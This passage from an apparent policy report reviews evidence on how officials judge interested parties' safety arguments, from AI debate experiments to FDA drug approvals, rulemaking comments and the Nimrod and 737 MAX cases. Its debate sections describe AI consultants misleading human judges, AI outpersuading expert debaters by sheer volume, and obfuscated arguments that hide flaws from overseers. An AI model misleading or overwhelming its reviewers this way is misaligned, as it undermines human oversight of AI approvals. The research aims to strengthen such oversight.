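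The members of these groups never met. By the same arithmetic as for the five commissioners, a majority of three people who are each right 60% of the time would be right about 65% of the time, so voting itself roughly accounts for the groups' higher accuracy. Weighting votes by confidence changed the final result in only about two of the 72 groups, so the experiment is weak evidence for weighting. But confidence was somewhat informative after a debate. In the combined sample of people who had read debates, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher.

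Discussion helped less than voting. In another experiment, 127 people read debates and then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. A committee might therefore do better to record each member's view before discussion starts. However, these were short chats between strangers, without the staff and documents of a hearing.

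More worryingly, Carro and colleagues found that wrong positions seemed more persuasive than right ones in panels of AI judges. They instructed some copies of one model to hold a true belief about the topic and others to hold a false one. In panels of three, outnumbered judges with the true belief abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief adopted the correct answer 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

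The pattern reversed when the panels contained different models that had been given different personal backgrounds. In mixed panels of seven, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The difference between mixed and identical panels of seven was the only one that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The models may simply have held the false beliefs more firmly.

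This is a reason to test whether committees of people with similar training make the same mistake, but it isn't evidence that they do. The human discussions showed no such pattern, and switches in the two directions were about equally common.

### Judges who already had a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on COVID-19, a subject many people have strong feelings about. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They assessed factual claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. The advocates were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them. There were 448 sessions of each format.

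Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. People with mainstream views were 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. About half of this gap came from debate making them more accurate, and the other half came from consultants misleading them. Sceptics were 5 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

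Rahman and colleagues also report results separately for when the consultant was right and when they were wrong, so readers can calculate how often judges accepted each kind of argument.

| Consultant's position | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the judge's first answer | 90% | 81% | 9 points |
| Contradicted the judge's first answer | 75% | 51% | 24 points |
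| All consultancy sessions | 84% | 63% | 21 points |

Judges were much worse at spotting a wrong argument when they already believed its conclusion. A legislator who is enthusiastic about AI might have the same trouble with an unsound safety case. Even when judges initially disagreed with a wrong consultant, the consultant talked them out of their correct answer about half the time. In debate, judges sided with the correct advocate 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%, and the difference gives a sensitivity of 40 points.

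These rates also show why the share of wrong consultants matters. Suppose 90% of developers' safety cases are sound, and officials accept sound and unsound cases at the rates in the last row. About 8% of approvals would be unsound, compared with 10% if officials approved everything, and they would reject about 14 sound cases in every 100 submissions. If only half of the cases were sound, about 43% of approvals would be unsound. These figures assume that officials would accept cases at the same rates in both situations, but they would probably become more trusting if they thought developers were nearly always right.

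### An adviser who is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested what people do when they know that an adviser is reliable but not perfect. In their first study, 192 people answered questions about medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question an AI model, which the researchers told them was usually but not always correct. The model's initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions.

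After talking to the model, people answered 71% of questions correctly, compared with 75% for the model alone, so they would have done better by accepting its answers. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a very short debate. Reading these arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, but the people who read them followed the model less closely and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong.

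That last result came from an exploratory analysis, but it concerns the mistakes that matter most when someone approves a dangerous system. This adviser is right 75% of the time, so a judge who accepts every answer gets 75% right without catching a mistake. When advisers are usually right, judges can therefore score well on overall accuracy by deferring to them. The value of having both sides argued depends on how much worse it is to approve an unsound case than to delay a sound one.

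The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each and asked them to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online. Everyone first saw an AI model's answer, which was again right 75% of the time. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by the same model. The list didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to be useful.

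Their own research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This happened even in the part of the study that paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew surer whenever they confirmed any part of the model's explanation. An official could make the same mistake with a safety case by checking ten references, finding them accurate and concluding that the argument holds.

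Ten other people answered the questions without AI advice, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, although another two did worse than nearly everyone. The group is too small to show that advice does harm, but the results suggest a simple precaution of having a reviewer form an independent view of the evidence before reading the developer's conclusion.

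### Safety arguments written with AI

In most of these experiments, the advocate was an AI model. Developers can use such models to draft their own safety cases. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In one study, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

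The debaters moved people's views by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later study, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them see what the AI would have written in their place, and they were still 4.1 points behind the AI systems. The AI systems also raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

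The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they gave. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI systems write at human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

This makes Haddon-Cave's complaint about safety cases padded for "thud factor" more relevant. A developer could use AI to answer every objection in detail within minutes, and an official might take the quantity as a sign of quality. A length limit might help, but it could also cut out evidence that a specialist needs. Critics can use AI too, which would restore some balance if they had equally good models and access to the same records, but the developer of a new model may have a better one than anyone outside the company.

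Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of opinion on questions without a correct answer, so their results are evidence about persuasiveness but not sensitivity. Their experiments also used chats that lasted a quarter of an hour, whereas a safety case is a document that people can study for months. AI could even make sound arguments clearer, and so raise their acceptance rate more than that of unsound ones, but the consultancy results give little reason to expect this when nobody argues the other side.

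### From two statements to a safety case

The questions in the debate experiments were short, and a single fact could settle many of them. A safety case may contain hundreds of connected claims, and a critic has to find the weak one and then explain to a lay official why the conclusion depends on it. Researchers who study debate also worry about obfuscated arguments, which are so long and complicated that an honest opponent may know they contain a mistake but be unable to find it. Debaters had little room to make such an argument in a 100-word turn about Concorde.

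The two sides were also better matched than a developer and its critics usually are. The same model argued for both answers, with equal space and at no expense to itself. Dewatripont and Tirole defended paid advocates largely as a way to get evidence collected, whereas the advocates in these experiments mostly used what they already knew or what the experimenters gave them. The judges also could not ask for another test or approve a limited release.

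The hardest condition to reproduce in an experiment is a question whose answer nobody knows. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had AI models argue about 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions before an AI judge. The models won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. But a second AI judge, comparing each model's arguments for and against its own position, rated the arguments against it as better. In one format, the advocate who spoke second also had a significant advantage. Without correct answers, the researchers could not tell which verdicts were mistaken.

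Researchers could partly avoid this problem by planting a flaw in a realistic safety case and testing whether officials notice it, with and without a critic. Kovera and McAuliff used planted flaws to test judges. The officials' choice would still differ from the one in the debate experiments, where judges knew that one of the two statements was true and the other false. With a real safety case, the critic may be right that the argument is flawed even if the system is harmless.

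## Records of drug approvals and agency rulemaking

Regulators routinely judge arguments from interested companies, and some of their decisions leave detailed public records. Researchers have compared these decisions with the advice of outside experts and with the harm that followed. Much of this research concerns drug approvals in the United States. Other research examines the comments that companies and others send to federal agencies about proposed regulations.

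### How the FDA decides on a drug

To sell a new medicine in the United States, a company must convince the FDA that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The company, known as the sponsor, usually designs and pays for the trials and submits the results. Its application therefore resembles a safety case with an added claim that the product works. FDA physicians and statisticians normally receive data on individual patients, so they can rerun the sponsor's analysis instead of taking it on trust.

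For some drugs, the agency also convenes an advisory committee. Most members are independent medical and scientific experts, while others represent patients, consumers or industry (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*). The committee meets in public, often hears from outside speakers and usually votes. Senior FDA officials then make the decision and may go against the vote.

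Most of these officials are doctors or scientists, and few of the bodies that receive safety cases have comparable staff. The officials' decisions therefore can't show how well a legislature would judge a safety case on its own. They are better evidence of how often people in authority follow expert advice when they don't have to, and of what may lead them to depart from it.

### Votes and decisions

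The FDA usually follows the recommendations of its advisory committees. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 and found that the agency departed from the committee's recommendation 22% of the time. In three-quarters of these disagreements, the agency was more restrictive than the committee. Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided.

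Daval and colleagues studied 409 meetings on prescription drugs between 2010 and 2021 and found that FDA actions matched 88% of the votes. But when the two disagreed about a new drug, the FDA had usually approved the drug after a vote against it. Much of the apparent contradiction with the earlier result comes from how long the researchers waited before checking the FDA's decision. The table gives the figures for new drugs, with the gap in the last column calculated from the counts.

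| When Daval and colleagues checked | Approved after a vote in favour | Approved after a vote against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year after the vote | 127 of 149 (85%) | 8 of 66 (12%) | 73 points |
| November 2022 | 142 of 147 (97%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 63 points |

After one year, 22 drugs with favourable votes still lacked approval, and 8 with unfavourable votes had it. The FDA was therefore the more cautious party in 73% of disagreements, almost exactly as Zhang and colleagues found. By November 2022 the balance had reversed, because the agency had gone on approving drugs from both groups. (The later figures leave out eight votes that a second vote replaced.)

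The gap in the table measures agreement with the committee. It is not a sensitivity score, because if the committee misjudged a drug, an official who followed its advice made the same mistake.

Approval after a negative vote doesn't always mean that the FDA overruled the experts. The median wait for an approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one, so sponsors often had time to collect more evidence after an unfavourable vote. The FDA held second votes on six drugs that committees had first rejected. All six won the second vote, and the agency approved them. In most other cases, it didn't ask the committee again, so no outside panel could assess whether the new evidence answered the committee's objections. For two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib, the committees had advised waiting for trial results, but the FDA approved the drugs before the results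 were available.

The FDA's high rate of agreement with its advisory committees doesn't show that their votes change its decisions. Daval and colleagues mention three possibilities: the advisers persuade the FDA, they predict what it was going to do anyway, or it organises the committee to favour the decision it wants. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) found only one study designed to estimate the votes' influence. In it, Lavertu and Weimer estimated that a larger share of votes in favour raised the probability of approval and shortened the wait. Unless they fully accounted for the strength of the evidence, this pattern could also arise because both the committee and the agency favour strong applications.

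The FDA also chooses which drugs to send to a committee. It held 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. According to research that Forrest and colleagues cite, a committee had reviewed 59% of the new drugs approved in 2011 and 6% of those approved in 2021. If officials avoid meetings when they expect unwelcome advice, the agreement rate will be higher than it would be if every drug went to a committee. A developer or minister who can decide whether to ask for an external review of a safety case could avoid unwelcome advice in the same way.

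### Decisions just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund FDA reviews, and the agency has worked to deadlines. It has six months to review a high-priority drug and, since 1997, ten months for most others. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems. FDA officials disputed their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures.

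KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the study's original and corrected figures. The corrected figures cover drugs approved between 1993 and 2005. Of the 88 approved near a deadline, 15% later received a "black box" warning (the most serious kind on a US drug label) or left the market, compared with 5% of the other 226. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

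These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs near the deadlines and 11 others, so a few errors could change them noticeably. If four of the 13 were mistakes, the rate near deadlines would fall to about 10%. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but he said the FDA had missed many too.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, examined a longer period and more kinds of safety problem. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had worse safety records. They argue that a missed deadline is immediately obvious and may cost the agency money, whereas the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and takes years to appear. Evidence from advisory committee meetings suggested that hurried officials might neglect the last stages of a review,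 such as deciding what the label should say about risks.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounders. When they corrected both problems, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied the time of year when drugs were approved instead of the legal deadlines. About 20% of approvals came in surges before the December holidays, compared with about 8% in an average month. Drugs approved in these surges, which the paper calls "desk-clearing", had more adverse outcomes, and the most rushed drugs had the worst problems. Confounding is a less likely explanation here because the date of the holidays is unrelated to how dangerous a drug is,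 although officials could still choose which applications to finish before they leave. The effect of the legal deadlines remains in dispute, but this result makes it more plausible that hurried officials accept more bad arguments.

### Why later harm is a rough measure

Carpenter and colleagues distinguish how carefully officials did their work from how good the outcome was. Later safety problems are evidence about the outcome, and even careful officials will approve some drugs that cause harm. Suppose a trial of 3,000 patients finds no case of liver failure. By the same arithmetic as for the 40 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If a million people then take the drug, up to 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure even though everyone read the trial correctly.

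A warning doesn't necessarily mean that approval was a mistake, since a drug with serious side effects may still save far more people than it hurts. It is harder to see the mistake of approving a harmless drug that doesn't work, because the drug may never receive a safety warning and so would count as a success in these studies.

The other difficulty is that rejected drugs leave no such record. Without knowing how many sound applications the FDA rejected, researchers can't calculate its sensitivity or tell whether it is discerning or merely strict.

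Comparisons between groups of approved drugs avoid part of this problem. Bad luck and imperfect warnings should affect drugs approved in December about as much as those approved in October, so a difference between the two groups may reflect how much care officials took. The studies of committee votes, by contrast, compare decisions with the best expert opinion at the time but don't check whether that opinion was right.

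### Eteplirsen

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys, and usually kills them as young adults. Patients make almost none of the protein dystrophin. Eteplirsen, a drug made by Sarepta, helps some of them produce a shortened form of it. The central trial included only 12 boys, and the claim that the drug slowed their decline depended on a comparison with patients outside the trial.

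Dozens of patients, parents and doctors asked an FDA committee to support eteplirsen in April 2016, but the committee voted against it. The FDA's scientific reviewers also opposed approval. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, overruled them, and the agency approved the drug that September. Forrest and colleagues note that she had raised concern that rejection could threaten the manufacturer's financial viability.

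The FDA's accelerated approval procedure lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, which the company must then confirm in a further trial. Here the measure was dystrophin, which rose slightly in treated boys. Woodcock defended approval by arguing that even a small increase might help and that the agency should be flexible about a fatal disease with few treatments. Critics replied that the increase, which in one study was from an average of 0.16% to 0.44% of the normal level, was too small to predict anything.

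Later evidence hasn't settled the argument. Several comparisons with outside patients suggested that boys on eteplirsen declined more slowly, but differences in their care or in the families who sought treatment could explain this. European regulators refused to authorise the drug in 2018. By the end of 2024, eight years after the approval, the trial meant to confirm the benefit had not reported its results.

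### Aducanumab

In 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, because an interim analysis suggested that they would fail. When more data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined about 22% more slowly than those on a placebo, but the other trial showed no such benefit. In November 2020, the FDA's committee voted on whether these results were enough to establish that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

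Patients and the Alzheimer's Association, a large charity, had campaigned for access. The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021 because the drug cleared deposits of the protein amyloid from the brain. Its officials argued that clearing amyloid was reasonably likely to slow the disease, and that people with no comparable treatment shouldn't have to wait for another trial. They could also say that the committee hadn't voted on this argument, but that was because the agency hadn't asked it to.

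Critics pointed out that earlier drugs had reduced amyloid without helping patients. Scans also showed swelling or bleeding in the brain in about 40% of those on the high dose. According to Forrest and colleagues, a congressional inquiry found that the review was "atypical" and involved inappropriate collaboration between the FDA and the sponsor.

Two other drugs that clear amyloid, lecanemab and donanemab, modestly slowed patients' decline in trials reported in 2022 and 2023. These results support the FDA's reasoning about amyloid and make the critics' doubts look weaker, but they don't show that aducanumab helped anyone. Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial, citing its priorities rather than any concern about safety or effectiveness.

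Committees doubted indirect measures for other drugs too. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, summarised research on drugs that were approved after committees voted against them. In three of those cases, the committee had found too little evidence that the indirect measure predicted a benefit for patients. An AI developer also relies on an indirect measure when it uses a model's test score to predict how safe the model will be in use.

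Patient advocates may have influenced both approvals, but two cases chosen because they were controversial can't show how often this happens. The advocates' testimony was relevant because patients know better than statisticians what another year of walking is worth and how much risk they would accept for it. But the testimony couldn't establish whether the drug would give them that year.

### Comments on proposed regulations

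U.S. federal agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and accept public comments on it, often for 30 to 60 days. They must consider the comments before they issue the final rule. Companies affected by the rule can argue in their comments that a product is safer than the agency thinks or that a precaution would cost too much.

Businesses seem to gain more from commenting on proposed rules than other commenters do. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters had an important influence on the content of the final rules, while other commenters did not, and that the influence of business grew as its share of the comments increased.

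This could mean that agencies favour business, or that businesses send better evidence. A study of 90 rules on toxic substances by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters gives some support to the second explanation. Regulated firms wrote the vast majority of the detailed comments, according to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*. Groups representing the people the rules would protect sent only a few, mostly general comments, which gave officials few specific changes to adopt.

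But a detailed comment may still be inaccurate. A company has reason to explain at length why a safety limit is too strict and little reason to mention evidence that it is too lax. The agency is in much the same position as the regulator who hears from a rich developer and a poorly funded critic. The firms in the toxics study also dominated informal meetings with officials, so some of their influence may have come from those meetings rather than from their written comments.

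### When the supporters have had a grant

A sceptical official might discount a company's claims but give them more weight if a charity or research group agrees. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) tested whether companies' donations undermine this check. It matched comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants from the charitable foundations of large corporations.

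Bertrand and colleagues found that a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the previous year. They compared each nonprofit and company pair with itself at other times, so a long-standing shared interest doesn't explain the increase. The nonprofits' comments were also closer in wording to the donor's than other comments on the same rule were, and the resemblance was greatest in the year after a grant. In a separate check, the researchers found that the nonprofits weren't using similar words to argue the opposite.

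When a recent recipient of a company's grant had also commented, the agency's published discussion of the final rule was more similar to the company's own comment and more likely to cite the company. This is good evidence that agencies paid attention to the company's comment, but weaker evidence that they agreed with it, since an official may repeat an argument in order to reject it.

Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that nonprofits change what they say in return for money. The researchers' examples include a $1 million donation from the Coca-Cola Foundation to a professional association of children's dentists. The association had called soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay, but around the time of the gift it began to describe the evidence as unclear. The other, more innocent explanation is that companies give money to groups that already agree with them and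 couldn't otherwise afford to comment.

Even the innocent version, in which nobody changes their mind or writes anything false, can mislead an agency. Suppose 12 nonprofits have a view on a company's safety claim, and eight of them think it is wrong. If only half of each side can afford to comment, the agency receives four comments against the claim and two in favour. If the company then pays for its other two supporters to take part, the agency receives four on each side and may conclude that independent opinion is evenly split.

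Lay judges face the same problem. Bertrand and colleagues describe a New York judge who, in striking down a limit on the size of sugary drinks, cited briefs from two nonprofits that had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. The grants in their study were hard to trace, which makes it harder for officials to discount such support the way jurors and physicians discount research with a declared commercial funder. An executive at the chemical company Monsanto wrote in a leaked email that the company should stay in the background to avoid harming the credibility of the information.

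### Too much to read

An agency can also lose control of a decision because it receives more material than it can examine. Wagner, in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure*, calls this "information capture". A company can dominate the outcome of a rule by submitting so much technical information that few people outside the industry can follow the argument.

Wagner blames Congress and the courts for not requiring anyone to filter the material. An agency has to respond to detailed comments for its rule to survive a lawsuit, and a company that leaves a point out of its comments may be unable to raise it in court later. Both sides therefore have reason to include too much. As the record grows, other groups no longer have the resources to take part, and the agency loses critics who might have pointed out which material mattered.

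The economic models of disclosure mostly assume that reading takes no time. But if a reviewer has time to check only 2,000 pages, chosen at random, and one page contains a fatal flaw, she has an 80% chance of finding it in a 2,500-page file and a 10% chance in a 20,000-page one. An experienced reviewer would do better because she knows where to look, but a lay official might not do much better than chance.

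A careful company facing a strict regulator may send everything it has, so a legislator can't treat a long safety case as a sign of bad faith. The FDA handles long submissions partly by having specialists who can work with the underlying data, which is expensive.

### Information and pressure

Companies and patient groups can influence officials through information or pressure. Information changes what officials believe, for example about how well a drug works or what patients want. Pressure changes the consequences they face for a decision, such as bad publicity or an angry call from a member of Congress. Responding to information may make officials more sensitive to the quality of an argument, while pressure works equally well whether the argument is sound or not.

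It is hard to tell whether the FDA is responding to political pressure or to medical need. In research by Carpenter that Forrest and colleagues review, the FDA worked faster on drugs for diseases with wealthier advocacy groups and more media coverage. Carpenter attributes this to the political cost of delay. But journalists may write more about diseases that are especially severe or untreatable, and the FDA has good reason to hurry in those cases.

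Zhang and colleagues' results seem more reassuring. Whether the FDA departed from the committee's advice had no detectable association with media coverage, speakers at public hearings or committee members' conflicts of interest. However, the committee hears the same speakers and reads the same newspapers as the agency. If a moving speech persuaded both, they would agree and the speech would appear to have had no effect.

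A company's reputation raises a similar problem. In another study in the same review, J. W. Kim found that firms with higher scientific standing received faster approvals, particularly when there was more uncertainty about the drug. Reputation may have been good evidence of the quality of the work, or officials may have relied on it instead of checking the work. Carpenter's research, however, found that firms' characteristics had little or no effect on approval times.

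There is little evidence on any of these questions. Forrest and colleagues found only 15 studies of how factors other than clinical evidence influence FDA approvals, and more than half came from two research programmes. Ten used speed as their main outcome, and few accounted for the strength of the clinical evidence. No study tested whether lobbying by members of Congress or the movement of staff between the FDA and industry affected approvals. Forrest and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean there was no influence, because informal influence is difficult to measure.

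Researchers have learned somewhat more about pressure in rulemaking. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favours stronger regulation, summarises a study by Haeder and Yackee of meetings at the White House office that reviews agency rules. Rules tended to change more when there was more lobbying at the office, and the process tended to favour business. Political pressure may not explain all of this, because lobbyists can also bring facts to a meeting, and they probably ask for more meetings when they expect to get something. *Policy Influence*, a dissertation chapter on public pressure campaigns, notes similarly that groups may decide whether to campaign according to their chances of success. It also reports that coalitions do better when they mobilise more members of Congress, who side disproportionately with private interests.

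None of the comment studies separates sound claims from unsound ones. Yackee and Yackee measured influence on the content of rules, and Bertrand and colleagues compared wording. A false comment could score as highly as a true one on either measure. To estimate an agency's sensitivity, researchers would need specialists to grade the technical claims in a sample of comments without knowing who had sent them or what the agency had decided. They could then check whether the agency accepted sound claims more often, and whether a company's name or a friendly nonprofit's support made it more likely to accept unsound ones.

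## Case reports from aviation, self-driving cars and nuclear waste

Inquiries and court rulings sometimes show whether anybody read a company's argument and what happened to the doubts people raised, which approval statistics can't show. This section covers four well-documented approvals sought by companies with a stake in the outcome: those of a British military aircraft, an American airliner, two Californian robotaxi services and a Swedish nuclear waste store. Some of the decision-makers were engineers and others were political appointees or ministers, so the records also give some idea of which mistakes expertise prevents.

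### The Nimrod

The Nimrod was a British maritime patrol aircraft that entered service in 1969. Military regulations began to require safety cases in 2002, and BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work on the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) team that managed the aircraft completed the final phase, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Their documents presented the aircraft as safe. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

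The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. According to the executive summary of his 2009 review, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. The safety case listed this danger as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified.

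The MOD team and QinetiQ's representatives should have been hard to fool, but the MOD team didn't read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without having read any of them. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session, according to Haddon-Cave. The MOD team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Nobody made the case that the Nimrod was unsafe. The engineers and crews at its home base had no part in the safety case, and few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave's 2013 speech, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, described an organisation that rewarded conformity more than awkward questions. Many people assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. By the same arithmetic as for the 40 failed attempts, 30 years without a particular kind of accident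 is compatible with a yearly risk of nearly 10%. The permanent refuelling equipment also dated only from about 1989, so part of the 30-year record was for an aircraft without it.

The Independent reported that Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: five from the MOD, three from BAE Systems and two from QinetiQ. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its procedures. The MOD accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases "invaluable", but he wanted the armed forces to write their own, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft.

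The Nimrod case is weak evidence about whether people can judge a technical argument, because hardly anyone involved tried to judge it. A minister with no engineering training could have asked how many hazards were still open, and an honest answer would probably have prevented the sign-off. The case is better evidence about endorsements, because QinetiQ's signature looked like a second expert opinion even though QinetiQ would apparently have signed whatever BAE Systems had written.

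### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could automatically push the nose down. Boeing maintained that pilots of the previous 737 could fly the new one without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training turned out to be necessary.

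The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft, is an expert regulator, but it authorises employees of the manufacturer to do much of the checking on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the MAX to Boeing, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. Some delegation is hard to avoid because the FAA could never employ enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, but these employees had to judge work that their own employer wanted approved.

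MCAS also changed during the review. The early design could move the horizontal part of the tail by at most 0.6 degrees, and only at high speed. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by 2.5 degrees at a time, and one faulty sensor could set it off. The inspector general found that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing this change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training did not. Approving an AI model based on tests of an earlier version would be a similar mistake.

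Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. Business Jet Traveler reported that the faulty assumptions about pilots' response times were among the investigation's main findings.

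Airline pilots might have challenged these assumptions, but most had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016, a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to let the company leave it out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. This decision affected pilots' training and also kept the design from the people outside Boeing who were best able to criticise it.

The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018, a false sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight, which crashed and killed 189 people. The FAA then estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its roughly 45-year lifetime, or about one every three years. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in a similar way and killed 157 people.

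The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) adds that the investigators found a culture of concealment, and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who represented the FAA. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators also attributed the FAA's failures to "regulatory capture". The claim of regulatory capture is a judgement about motives by the staff of the committee's Democratic majority, and is less certain than the record of what Boeing did and didn't tell the FAA.

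Intent to mislead is also hard to establish. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury acquitted one of them, Mark Forkner, the following year. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers hadn't told him about the change to MCAS either. If so, the FAA received a false description of the software partly because the people describing it had incomplete information.

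The FAA's engineers had the training that lay decision-makers lack, but they couldn't find the flaw in a design they hadn't seen. Legislators should therefore ask both whether a regulator's staff are competent and who decides what information they receive.

### Two robotaxi companies, one vote

On 10 August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed General Motors' Cruise and Alphabet's Waymo to expand their robotaxi services in San Francisco. Both companies already carried passengers in cars without drivers. The main change was that they could now charge for rides across the city at any hour (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares*, 2023).

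The companies claimed that their cars were safer than human drivers. That April, Cruise had reported 54% fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles than it would expect from people driving in similar conditions. A million miles provides some evidence about minor collisions but almost none about deaths. American drivers kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, and a million miles without a death is compatible with a rate more than 200 times as high.

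The commissioners, whom the governor appoints, didn't have to decide whether the claim was true. Waymo had met the existing requirements and filed a complete application, according to the CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023), with a passenger safety plan that "reasonably addresses its proposed service". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was responsible for judging whether the cars could drive safely, and it had already given both companies permits. The commissioners therefore relied on a review that the DMV had done for a related but different purpose.

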